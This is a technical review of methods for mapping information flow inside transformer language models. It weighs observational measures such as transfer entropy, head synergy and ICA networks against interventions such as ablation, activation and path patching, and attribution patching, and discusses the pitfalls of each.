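The repeated subsampling in step 3 protects against links that appear by chance, but not against errors that affect the whole data set. In the earlier example with A, B and C, a linear regression found a false link from A to C because a linear model was wrong for the data. Nearly every large subsample would produce the same false link.

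Step 2 has a more basic problem, because conditioning on everything before X, like conditioning on the whole residual stream, makes the exact score zero for every link. A positive score must then come from leaving something out of the condition or from the limits of the estimator. The amount of data also matters. The page's example command uses 40 prompts, and a last-layer head in GPT-2 small has 132 heads in earlier layers. If each prompt supplied one sample, a linear regression on 131 of those heads could fit all 40 samples perfectly, so adding the remaining head would not improve the fit.

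The project's pages also describe the script for this recipe in three different ways. According to the page above, it computes conditional mutual information. According to the Mechanistic Validity page on transfer entropy, it changes one component's activation and measures the effect downstream. Mechanistic Validity's *C08 — Observational Causal Sensitivity Estimation* describes it as multiplying a gradient (how strongly the target responds to small changes in the source) by how much the source naturally varies. If gradients are unavailable, it substitutes the share of the target's variance that a regression on the source explains.

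These are different measurements, as the earlier example of two wirings shows. In both wirings, A and B equal a fair bit m in the input, but B copies A in one and m in the other. Suppose the copying is linear.

| Measurement | B reads A | B reads the input |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional mutual information, given m | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Variance of B that a regression on A explains | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient × variance of A | 0.25 | 0 |
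| Effect on B of flipping A | B flips | None |

Only the last two distinguish the wirings, and both need more than recordings. Flipping A is an intervention, and computing the gradient requires the network's weights.

*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) instead treats pieces of text as the signals and uses the transformer to estimate the transfer entropy between them, with each token as a time step. A model trained to predict the next token already estimates the probabilities that the measure needs. For example, suppose a token has a probability of 1/8 given only the response so far, and 1/2 given the prompt as well. That token contributes log₂ 4, or 2 bits, to the estimated transfer from prompt to response. The total would measure how much the prompt helps to predict the response, but it would not identify which heads carried the information.

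### Synergy between attention heads

The most extensive study of this kind, by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, measures synergy and redundancy. Its nodes were attention heads in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite. Experts are separate MLP blocks that the model switches on or off for each token. The researchers gave the models prompts from six categories, from correcting grammar to writing a consoling dialogue. For each of the 100 tokens in a response, they recorded the size of each node's output.

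Their measure extends partial information decomposition to two targets. It describes how the current sizes of two heads predict the sizes of both heads at the next token. The study uses two of the decomposition's 16 terms, one for information that is redundant at both tokens and one for information that is synergistic at both.

A simplified case shows the difference between redundant and synergistic information. Suppose two heads each have an output that is either large or small. If both stay large for a long stretch and then both stay small, either one alone predicts the next sizes of both, so their information is redundant. Now suppose each head switches at random from token to token, but the two sizes match throughout one long stretch and differ throughout the next. The heads then carry synergistic information, because neither predicts anything alone, but together they show which kind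 of stretch the model is in and so whether the next two sizes will match.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues averaged each head's scores over all its pairs, ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other. In every model family, heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, while those in early and late layers were mostly redundant. Earlier work found a similar pattern in the human brain, with redundancy in sensory and motor areas and synergy in areas that combine information from several sources.

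To test whether the pattern was a by-product of the transformer's design, the researchers measured Pythia-1B, whose developers saved copies throughout training. The earliest copies had the same architecture, but their scores looked random. The rise in the middle layers appeared gradually during training. This is a good control for the architecture, but it does not show that the synergistic heads do anything important.

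The researchers tested how important heads were by removing them. They let the intact model write a response, gave the damaged model the same text at every step, and compared the two sets of next-token probabilities. This prevents an early difference from growing as the two models write different continuations. Removing the most synergistic heads first changed the probabilities more than removing heads in random order did. The researchers repeated the random-order removal five times. Removing experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite gave the same result.

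They also added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell much more than when they added noise to random heads, and noise in the most redundant heads had the smallest effect.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics while updating only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning, updating the synergistic half gave higher MATH scores than updating a random half (by about 1.4 standard deviations) or the redundant half (by about 5.0), with five runs of each kind. With supervised training, which teaches a model to reproduce worked solutions, the choice of half made no significant difference.

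These interventions all support the claim that the ranking picks out important heads, but they don't show why it does, because a head's rank is closely tied to its depth. The random heads came from the whole network, while the synergistic ones were concentrated in the middle layers. If damage to middle layers lowers mathematical performance more than damage elsewhere, any score that peaked in those layers would pass these tests. Comparing the synergistic heads with random heads from the same layers would show whether synergy identifies important heads better than depth alone.

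Another group obtained similar results with nearly the same method. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* recorded the sizes of head outputs while models answered ten school-level mathematics questions in up to 2,048 tokens each. The middle layers again had the highest synergy relative to redundancy. In Gemma 3 12B, removing the most synergistic heads reduced accuracy most, followed by removing random heads and then the most redundant heads. These controls have the same weakness. The layer pattern also depended on which outputs the researchers recorded. Synergy rose gradually with depth when they recorded MLP blocks alone, and showed a clear peak only when they recorded attention and MLP outputs together.

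The same paper offers a reason why middle layers might matter. The researchers gave the model patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same rule with different words. A classifier trained to recognise the rule in one vocabulary worked best on the other when it used the middle layers' outputs. The words themselves were harder to recover from those outputs. This shows that the middle layers contain information about the rule, but not which components brought it there.

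### Why the ranking does not trace routes

Synergy and redundancy, as these studies use them, have no direction, because swapping the two heads leaves both scores unchanged. The full decomposition contains directed terms, such as information that only head A holds now and only head B holds at the next token, but the ranking does not use them. Averaging each head's scores also discards the information about which other heads it is paired with.

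Two heads can also get a high score without either influencing the other. In the example with matching and differing sizes, the text could determine both heads' behaviour. The method also scores pairs of heads in the same layer, which cannot influence each other on a fixed text. Because it treats each token as one time step, it can miss influence that passes between layers within a single token.

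Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues built a network from the scores of individual pairs. Synergistic links formed a network in which most nodes were only a few steps apart, while redundant links formed separate clusters, as earlier researchers had found in the brain. Both findings concern functional connectivity, so a short path in the network is a chain of statistical relations and may not be a route that information takes.

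Recording only the size of a head's output loses most of its content. Suppose a head copies "Paris" in some texts and "Rome" in others, and the two output vectors have the same length. The recorded signal is then constant, so a connectivity measure would detect no information in it, even though the head's output carries the answer.

The size can also change for reasons unrelated to how much a head contributes. It is computed from the weighted average of the vectors that the head reads. If two of these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, full attention to either gives an output of length 1, while equal attention to both gives 0.71. The studies' formula also measures this average before the head's final matrix produces what the head writes to the residual stream. That matrix can amplify one vector and almost erase another of the same size. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge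 that size is a simplification and that their analysis of heads leaves out MLP blocks.

The scores also depend on how the researcher defines redundancy. According to Riedl and Rosas, the study defines it as the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide separately. They consider this standard for Gaussian signals but only an upper limit for many others. In a two-source decomposition, overstating redundancy by one bit also overstates synergy by one bit, because the total is fixed. Riedl and Rosas also note that the study measures synergy only between pairs of heads, so it would miss information that three or more provide jointly.

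### Functional networks from independent component analysis

Brain imaging researchers often look for functional networks, groups of areas whose activity rises and falls together. A common way to find them is independent component analysis (ICA). It treats the recorded signals as mixtures of a smaller number of sources and searches for sources that are as statistically independent as possible. Each source has a weight at every recording site, and the sites with large weights form one network.

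Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied ICA to the outputs of MLP blocks. They treat each number in a block's output vector as a neuron, which gives 9,216 neurons in GPT-2. ICA ignores the order of the tokens, so shuffling the outputs recorded for each token would give the same networks. The analysis therefore cannot show the direction in which information flows.

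For each kind of text (news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code), Liu and colleagues extracted ten networks from 100 texts and looked for similar ones in 100 others. They counted two networks as similar if they shared more than a fifth of their combined neurons. In total, they found 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen2.5-3B and only 19 in ChatGLM3-6B. They suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten networks are too few. The networks may also be less stable in larger models, and the counts are consistent with both explanations.

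To test whether the ten networks mattered, researchers trained GPT-2 on several tasks and then masked the neurons in all ten, which made up less than 2 per cent of the model's neurons. For comparison, they masked a random 15 per cent of neurons.

| Task for GPT-2 | Accuracy, no masking | Random 15% masked | Ten networks masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative review | 91.6% | 90.8% | 54.4% |
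| Topic of a news item | 86.1% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| Grammatical or not | 77.8% | 73.8% | 57.7% |
| Same meaning or not | 79.4% | 79.4% | 73.8% |

The difference is large, even though the control removes many more neurons. Individual networks differed widely, though, so belonging to a functional network was not enough to make a group of neurons important. On news topics, masking one network of 36 neurons reduced accuracy to 57.5 per cent, while masking another of 37 left it at 85.4 per cent.

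Masking was more destructive in the two larger models. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on reviews fell from 84.4 per cent to zero. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the model had stopped producing usable answers, which is different from losing the ability to judge reviews. Liu and colleagues give no table of random masking results for these models. ICA may have selected neurons with unusually large outputs, and removing those would disrupt the model whether or not they worked together. Masking an equal number of the most active neurons would test this.

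The reverse test kept only the neurons in the networks and masked the rest. With 512 networks, GPT-2 kept 1,606 of its 9,216 neurons, or 17 per cent, and classified news topics as well as the intact model. With ten networks, or 86 neurons, its accuracy was 68.5 per cent. A small part of the MLP output is therefore enough for this task, but the tables do not include random sets of the same size for comparison.

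A later study, *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), used such networks to check whether one model is derived from another, which does not depend on routes. The researchers ran both models on the same texts, extracted 64 networks from each and compared how each network's average activity changed from token to token. The best-matching pair of networks had a rank correlation of 0.95 for Llama 2 7B and its chat version, and 0.96 for Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-trained version. Each score is the highest of 4,096 pairs, so some of it is due to selection, but the researchers report that models from different families lack this consistent agreement. The method compares patterns of activity, so it still works after someone rearranges a model's weights to hide their origin.

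Correlation maps can also compare smaller networks. *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks* (Songdechakraiwut and Wu, 2025) treats each hidden neuron of a simple feedforward network as a node and correlates the neurons' responses to many inputs. Brain researchers usually keep only the correlations above some threshold, and the choice of threshold can change the map considerably. Songdechakraiwut and Wu instead raise the threshold gradually and record when the map splits into separate parts and when its loops disappear. This avoids an arbitrary choice, but the links are still undirected correlations.

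### Co-activation groups and their removal

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether co-activation identifies groups of heads that work together. Heads that activate together might share a function, but they might also have a common driver while contributing little to the output, or produce similar outputs that later components cancel. Xu therefore treated each group as a hypothesis, removed it from the model, and observed the effect.

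The signal was the largest attention weight a head gave to any token, measured at one position in each of 2,000 texts. Xu marked a head as focused on a text if this weight was above the head's own median, and as unfocused otherwise. A statistical model then predicted each head's state from the states of all the others, and a clustering method grouped the most strongly related heads. As with ICA, the analysis did not use time order.

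The grouping itself used no labels, but Xu used labels to choose the number of clusters and to favour testing groups whose heads were of a consistent type. The labels came from an existing classification of heads by where they attend, such as to the previous token or the first token. The tests therefore do not show how the method would perform without such knowledge.

Xu removed each chosen group of heads by setting their outputs to zero, and did the same with five random sets of the same size. The table shows the change in loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. An increase means worse predictions. The artificial texts contained repeated sequences that the model had to continue.

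| Model and texts | Heads removed | Change in loss | Change for random heads (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, artificial | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 |
| Pythia 1B, artificial | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 |
| OLMoE, natural, 637 selected texts | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 |
| OLMoE, natural, the other 1,363 texts | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 ± 0.07 |

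OLMo and Pythia are dense models, so they use all their weights for every token. Xu counts all four tests on these models as passes, but considers the pass for the 25-head Pythia group weak. In the OLMo test on artificial texts, all five heads were in the first layer. Removing them divided the typical probability of the correct token by about 6, compared with about 1.8 for random heads from the same layer. Removing all 16 heads in the layer increased the loss by 1.78, no more than removing these five.

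With only five random sets for comparison, the chosen heads would have come out as the most damaging of the six sets about one time in six even if they were no different from other heads in their layer. OLMo's accuracy on this artificial task was also only 1 per cent before Xu removed any heads. The result on natural text is more convincing, because removing the chosen heads cut accuracy from 27.8 to 10.4 per cent, while every random removal slightly improved the loss. But the ten chosen heads came from the first two layers, and Xu's general procedure draws random heads from the whole model, so the difference may arise partly because early layers matter more.

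The Pythia result on natural text depends on the measure used. The average loss rose by only 0.05, but the correct token's logit, its score before the model converts scores into probabilities, fell by 3.0. Xu prefers the logit as an indicator and concludes that later layers partly reconstructed the missing output. But the loss already measures the probability of the correct token, and a logit can fall by 3 without changing the prediction if every other token's logit also falls by 3. The fall in accuracy from 27.9 to 21.1 per cent is better evidence that the heads mattered.

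### A statistically real group that failed

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its 64 experts in every layer. On natural text, Xu's clusters matched the known types of heads barely better than chance, with an agreement of 0.006 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Xu suspected that different texts use different experts and so produce different patterns of co-activation, which cancel out when pooled. When Xu divided the texts into four sets by their use of experts, agreement was 0.191 in one of the sets, which had 637 texts.

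Dividing the texts at random would also produce some agreement by chance, especially when taking the best of four sets. Xu tried ten random divisions, and their best scores averaged 0.085 with a standard deviation of 0.035. The real division scored 3.05 standard deviations above this average, so the use of experts helps explain which heads act together.

The 22 heads that Xu chose from this set nevertheless failed the removal test, because removing them improved the model's predictions. The improvement was larger on texts outside the 637 in which Xu had found the group. If the heads had performed a function specific to those 637 texts, removing them should have done the most harm there. Xu concludes that their output was mostly noise for these predictions. Removing random heads also improved the loss on natural text in all three models, so part of the effect may come from the texts or from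 the abrupt way of removing heads. However, removing the chosen group improved the loss far more than removing random heads did.

Xu used a sensible correction and a careful test against chance, and found a real pattern in when heads focus their attention. An overseer who had seen only these statistics would have had good reason to believe in this group, but the removal test measured something else.

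Xu found the same gap in other signals that take little compute by testing models at different stages of training. In OLMo, after 2 billion tokens of training, the heads that would later attend to the first token did not yet do so. Their preference for it was 0.6, on a scale where Xu requires 30 to classify a head. Removing them still reduced accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than removing random heads. In Pythia, after 1 billion tokens, the heads that attend to the previous token already had a preference of 74, but removing them improved the loss. A head can therefore develop a clear attention pattern before or after it becomes useful.

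*Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem for heads that attend from verbs to their subjects and so appear to route grammatical information. Intervening on these heads had only a marginally larger effect than intervening on randomly selected heads by one measure, but a significantly larger effect by a measure based on all the next-word probabilities. The heads therefore have some influence, but less than their attention patterns suggest.

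### Testing links instead of components

Removing a group of attention heads and observing the output tests whether the heads matter, but not whether information passes from one to another, so it does not test a map of routes between them. A high connectivity score between two heads could be wrong even if removing either one greatly damaged the output.

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* includes an intervention that comes closer, though it works with whole layers. The researchers ran the model normally and recorded what an earlier layer added to the residual stream. They then subtracted this contribution from the input of one later layer, recomputed only that layer and measured how much its own contribution changed:

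dependence of the later layer on the earlier one = size of the change ÷ size of the later layer's normal contribution

For instance, if the later layer normally adds a vector of length 10 and the subtraction changes that vector by one of length 4, the score is 0.4. Because the other layers stay unchanged, the change cannot have passed through them. The scores form a directed map of direct influence between layers. The middle layers tended to have the largest effects on later ones.

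The high-synergy heads were also concentrated in the middle layers, so both analyses identify the same region as important. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* compares them only by region. To check an observational map of links, a researcher would need to do the same subtraction for pairs of heads and compare each pair's effect with its score. Testing a few hundred randomly chosen high-scoring pairs and as many low-scoring ones, rather than all 507,904 pairs in the modest model, would give a reasonable estimate of how often a high score corresponds to a direct influence.

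## Interventions inside transformers and their own errors

Ablation, which Xu used to test groups of attention heads, removes everything a component contributes, including work unrelated to the behavior the researcher wants to explain. Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces the component's activation with the one it produces on a similar text. Researchers can use both to check an observational map of a transformer, but interventions also produce errors, some of which would make a correct map look wrong.

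### Activation patching

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure. In the Eiffel Tower example, the steps would be:

1. Choose a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", and a corrupted prompt that changes only the fact of interest, "The Trevi Fountain stands in the city of".
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
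3. Run it on the corrupted prompt, but replace one component's activation with the saved value.
4. Measure how far the output moves towards the clean answer.

A common measure is the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Suppose it is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt and 2.5 after patching one head. Then:

share restored = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 2) ÷ (4 + 2) = 0.75

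Patching a head may restore three quarters of the difference partly because of what earlier components computed. The head's saved activation already reflects everything they did on the clean prompt, so patching a late head can restore the answer even if an early MLP block recalled the fact. The shares of different heads also don't have to add up to 1. When two heads each carry "Paris", patching either one alone restores the whole difference if one is enough, and nothing if the model needs both.

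Patching in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, reverses these results. Corrupting one of two interchangeable heads has no effect, while corrupting one of two heads that are both necessary breaks the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore warn that the two directions are not symmetric. Restoring an answer tests whether a component is sufficient, while breaking it tests whether the component is necessary.

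Patching can find only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. The correct answer to both prompts above is a city, so patching will miss components that establish this. The results also depend on how the effect is measured. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability of an answer by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability.

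### Path patching between two heads

Patching a component can affect everything after it, so the result doesn't show which later components responded. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to test one connection at a time. To find out whether head A directly influences head B:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
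2. Run the clean prompt again with A's corrupted output, hold the other heads at their clean values, and record what B now computes.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, give B the value from step 2, and let all later components respond.
4. Measure the change in the output.

In step 2, A's change can reach B only through the residual stream and the MLP blocks. This would distinguish the two wirings in the earlier example, which recordings cannot do.

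Wang and colleagues used path patching to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one name. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". On average, its logit for the correct name was 3.56 higher than for the other name. The researchers first looked for heads that directly affected these logits, then for heads that influenced those heads, and so on back towards the input. This avoided testing all 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers.

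The researchers found a circuit of 26 attention heads, where a circuit is a set of components and connections responsible for a behavior. "Name mover" heads copy a name to the end of the sentence, and four earlier heads steer them away from the name that appears twice. When they replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the logit difference.

*Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) applies the same tools to larger models and longer answers. It uses patching on models that solve logic problems step by step, and identifies about 3 per cent of the heads as important. Removing those heads greatly reduced accuracy on logic tests but only slightly on a general knowledge test. The paper's formula for path patching does not hold the heads between A and B fixed, so a high score can include influence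 that passed through a third head.

### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component or connection. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which gives the output's response to a very small change in each activation:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient

The estimate is exact if the output is linear between the two values, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose the output is max(0, x), and x is −1 in the clean run and 3 in the corrupted one. Patching x changes the output from 0 to 3, but the gradient at −1 is zero, so the estimated change is also zero.

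A version with integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between the two values. At −0.2, 0.6, 1.4, 2.2 and 3, the gradients are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Multiplying their average, 0.8, by the change of 4 gives 3.2, which is close to the true effect.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to trace routes between learned features rather than between heads. They train a replacement model in which sparsely active features replace the MLP blocks. For a given prompt, they then fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. This makes the direct effect of one feature on another easy to calculate from the weights.

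The replacement model leaves out how the attention heads compute where to attend. In the Eiffel Tower example, a graph might show a "Paris" feature at "Tower" raising the score for "Paris" at "of", but it would not show why a head at "of" attended to "Tower". The features also reconstruct the MLP outputs imperfectly, and the graph includes the missing part as error terms without showing what produced them. The graph's links are exact for the replacement model, but because of these gaps, researchers need to check them by intervening on the original model.

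### Attribution patching against information flow routes

*MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares attribution patching with information flow routes, a method that involves no intervention. This method links two components if the output vector of one closely resembles the input vector of the other. It needs only an ordinary run of the model, without a corrupted prompt, so it is the closest in the benchmark to an observational method.

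Each method ranks the connections in a model. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1 per cent, then 0.2 per cent, and so on up to the whole model, and replaces the other activations with values from a corrupted prompt. At each size, it calculates the share of the model's logit difference that the kept connections (the circuit) recover. The score is the average distance between this share and 1, so 0 is best.

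*MIB* also includes a small model trained to use a known circuit. The score for this model is the area under the ROC curve for finding the true connections, so 1 is best. The table shows this score first, then the scores for four of the benchmark's 11 combinations of an ordinary model and a task.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2, names (lower is better) | Llama 3.1, names | Llama 3.1, arithmetic | Llama 3.1, hard science questions |
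|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| With integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.28 | 0.02 | – | – | – |

Across all 11 combinations, information flow routes average 0.61, not much better than the 0.72 of a random ranking, and they do worse than random in three. Attribution patching averages 0.08, or 0.07 with integrated gradients. Both methods take little compute, so compute does not explain the difference. Attribution patching estimates each connection's effect on the answer, while information flow routes measure only how similar two vectors are.

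But the benchmark's scoring favours attribution patching. The score depends on the effect of replacing the original activations with ones from a corrupted prompt, and attribution patching estimates almost the same thing. On a test of finding known connections, information flow routes did as well as attribution patching with integrated gradients. This suggests that the large gap on the other models comes partly from the scoring, but the test covers only one small model and one task, so it doesn't show that the methods are equally good at finding routes.

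*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark, in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. Averaging several methods worked well, as did dropping connections whose estimated effect changed sign when the researchers resampled the data. But the gains were small where attribution patching already scored 0.03 or less, and some methods did not transfer between models. One method that rated whole paths scored 0.02 on the names task in GPT-2 and 0.57 on the same task in Qwen 2.5. The results include no new scores for information flow routes.

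### Transformers with known wiring

The most surprising result in the *MIB* table is that exact patching scored 0.28 on the known circuit, which is worse than random. *MIB* suggests two reasons why exact patching does not always rank first. The method is slow, so *MIB* ran it on fewer examples. It also tests each connection alone, which may not predict the effect of changing many together. Whatever the cause, the measured effect of changing one connection is not necessarily a good guide to the wiring.

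Researchers have two main ways to build transformers with known wiring. Tracr translates a short program directly into a transformer's weights. InterpBench provides models trained to follow a specified circuit, so their weights are learned, as in an ordinary model. With either, researchers can run the kind of check on a transformer that Jonas and Kording ran on a chip.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested four circuit-finding methods on ten InterpBench models and on four tasks in ordinary language models. They made every circuit the same size as the known circuit and measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the whole model. On one InterpBench model, circuits from attribution patching matched 26 per cent of the model's answers on average, while those from attribution patching with integrated gradients matched all of them.

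In another case, circuits found with integrated gradients matched 100 per cent of the model's answers, while the circuit its developers had built in matched 97.8 per cent. Reproducing a model's answers, even better than the built-in circuit does, therefore does not prove that a researcher has found the right circuit.

### Results depend on the replacement value

Removing a component means replacing its output, usually with zeros, its average activation or its activation on another prompt. The earlier MLP block adds the same vector whatever the text, so its average and its activation on another prompt are both that vector, and only replacing it with zeros has any effect. *The Neuroscience Lens*, a page from Mechanistic Validity's guide, therefore treats the type of replacement as part of the claim rather than a technical detail.

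Whole circuits show the same sensitivity. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), a circuit with 371 of the 528 components of Llama-3.2-1B scored a perfect 1.00 under patching, but 0.35 when everything outside the circuit was replaced with zeros.

Geng and colleagues measured how often the choice of replacement leads researchers to prefer the worse circuit. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from the same method and checked whether the usual score, based on how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the model's, favoured the circuit that matched fewer of the model's answers.

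| Replacement for the rest of the model | Wrong choices, ordinary language models | Wrong choices, InterpBench models |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from another prompt | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Average activations | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zeros | 41.2% | 28.9% |

The comparison favours activations from another prompt, because Geng and colleagues also used that replacement to decide which circuit was better. Many of the wrong choices were between circuits of similar quality, but some were serious. On one InterpBench model, they compared the known circuit with versions that had some components swapped for others. With zeros as the replacement, the worse circuit scored higher in 72 per cent of these comparisons, by an average of 61 percentage points.

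Their explanation is that the components inside a circuit also respond to the replaced signals, so the test changes the conditions under which the circuit works. To check this, they took 100 wrong choices and restored some of the replaced signals to their original values, without changing either circuit. This reversed 96 of the choices, including on prompts they had not used to select the signals. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of signals was enough. Because all 100 choices started out wrong, the result doesn't show how often the procedure would make a correct choice wrong.

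### Self-repair

Removing attention heads can also hide their importance. When Wang and colleagues removed all of GPT-2 small's name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, from 3.56 to about 3.4, because other heads took over their function. Someone who saw only this result would wrongly count it as evidence against an observational map that correctly showed information passing through the name movers.

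*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) uses a formula from earlier work to measure this self-repair:

change in logit difference ≈ −(direct effect of the head) + self-repair

For example, if a head directly adds 2 to the logit difference but removing it lowers the difference by only 0.6, self-repair is 1.4, or 70 per cent. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 study that found about this much compensation, and note that the remaining 30 per cent is usually still visible. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* found that self-repair for one name mover head increased as the model trained further on the names task.

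Researchers can look for backup heads by removing the main heads first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did this gradually in GPT-2 small. Removing a backup head lowered the logit difference by 0.047 with the main heads intact, 0.076 with them at half strength, and 0.104 with them fully removed. Similar heads chosen at random showed no such increase. The backup heads' contribution therefore grew steadily as the main heads were weakened, rather than increasing only once they were gone.

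Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, 2026) argue that much of what looks like repair is already happening before a head is removed. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference, and a later component, which they call a counterweight, always subtracts half of what the head adds. Together they contribute 1.5. If a researcher removes the head, the counterweight subtracts nothing, so the logit difference falls by 1.5 instead of 3. The counterweight appears to have repaired half the damage, but it followed the same rule before and after the removal.

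Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads in GPT-2 small's names circuit. Seven responded linearly to the strength of the intervention, and all seven offset its effect. The other three did not follow this rule, so it may not explain all self-repair.

Observational methods rely on recordings of the intact model. These recordings may contain evidence of a counterweight's relationship to the head, because the counterweight responds to the head in ordinary runs, but they could not show that a backup would take over if it starts working only after damage.

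### Opening a path that is normally unused

Researchers who believe that one direction within an activation represents a particular fact sometimes patch only that direction. Geng and colleagues point to earlier studies in which such a patch changed the output through a dormant pathway, one that the model does not normally use for the task.

Suppose an activation is (1, 0) for Paris and (−1, 0) for Rome. Later components do not use the first number and add the second to the score for "Paris", so neither activation affects the score.

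Suppose a researcher patches along the diagonal, the direction in which both numbers increase equally. Matching the Rome activation to the Paris activation in that direction changes it from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The score for "Paris" rises because the second number is now 1. This seems to show where the model uses the city, but the patch has used a difference in the first number, which has no effect on the output, to activate a connection through the second number that was inactive for both cities. Patching the whole activation would have given (1, 0) and correctly shown no effect.

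### Explanations for random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the large number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that neural network research has a similar problem, since several of its methods give plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

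The paper demonstrates this with BERT, an early language model, with all its weights set at random. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some patterns of activity correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove the weak correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss statistically, because even random weights preserve some information about the words. The mistake would be to conclude from it that the network had learned to judge reviews.

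Causal methods can also mislead. The paper cites exhaustive searches of small networks that found many incompatible explanations for one behavior, even when the weights were random. It attributes much of this to overdetermination, in which several mechanisms can each produce the behavior on their own. For instance, if two attention heads both carry "Paris", a circuit with either head can pass a test of sufficiency. A researcher who stops after finding one will give an incomplete account of how the model works.

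Wang and colleagues looked for such omissions by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then comparing the effects. They differed little for random sets of heads. But when the researchers searched for sets that would make the effects differ, they found a gap of up to 3.09 in the logit difference, or 87 per cent of its original value, so even their carefully tested circuit was incomplete.

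*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post about a toy network, shows that connections are especially hard to identify. Several circuits perfectly passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity. Patching the rest of the network instead of the circuit singled out one set of components. However, different sets of connections among those components still got identical scores, so the tests did not identify the routes between them.

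*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state what the explanation should predict, report their uncertainty, and compare the result with a null model, such as the same network with random weights. If a probe were 80 per cent accurate on a trained network and 76 per cent on random copies, only 4 points of its accuracy would be evidence of learning. Researchers can test narrower questions by randomising a single block or by using a partly trained model, as Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did when they measured synergy in early checkpoints of Pythia.

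Null models help to identify false discoveries, but they can't distinguish between two explanations that both do far better than chance. For overdetermination, the paper recommends testing the network further, usually with more targeted interventions.

### Why interventions are still the better check

Interventions can resolve questions that recordings leave open, as with the two wirings. In a transformer, software can target a single component far more precisely than electrical stimulation can target a neuron.

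Further interventions can also reveal or correct many errors in interventions. Removing backup heads together with the main ones exposes self-repair. Repeating a test with another replacement value shows whether the first result depended on that value, and patching the whole activation can reveal that a change along one direction activated an otherwise unused path. Geng and colleagues, for example, reversed wrong choices by changing only the conditions of the test. An observational method that conditions on the whole residual stream has no comparable remedy, because it would still give every link a score of zero with more recordings.

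Dead salmon results weaken this argument less than they might seem to. If patching a component changes a random network's output, the component does affect that output. The mistake is to describe the effect as a learned mechanism. A high transfer entropy between two heads can also be a correct measurement, but a researcher needs further assumptions to infer influence from it.

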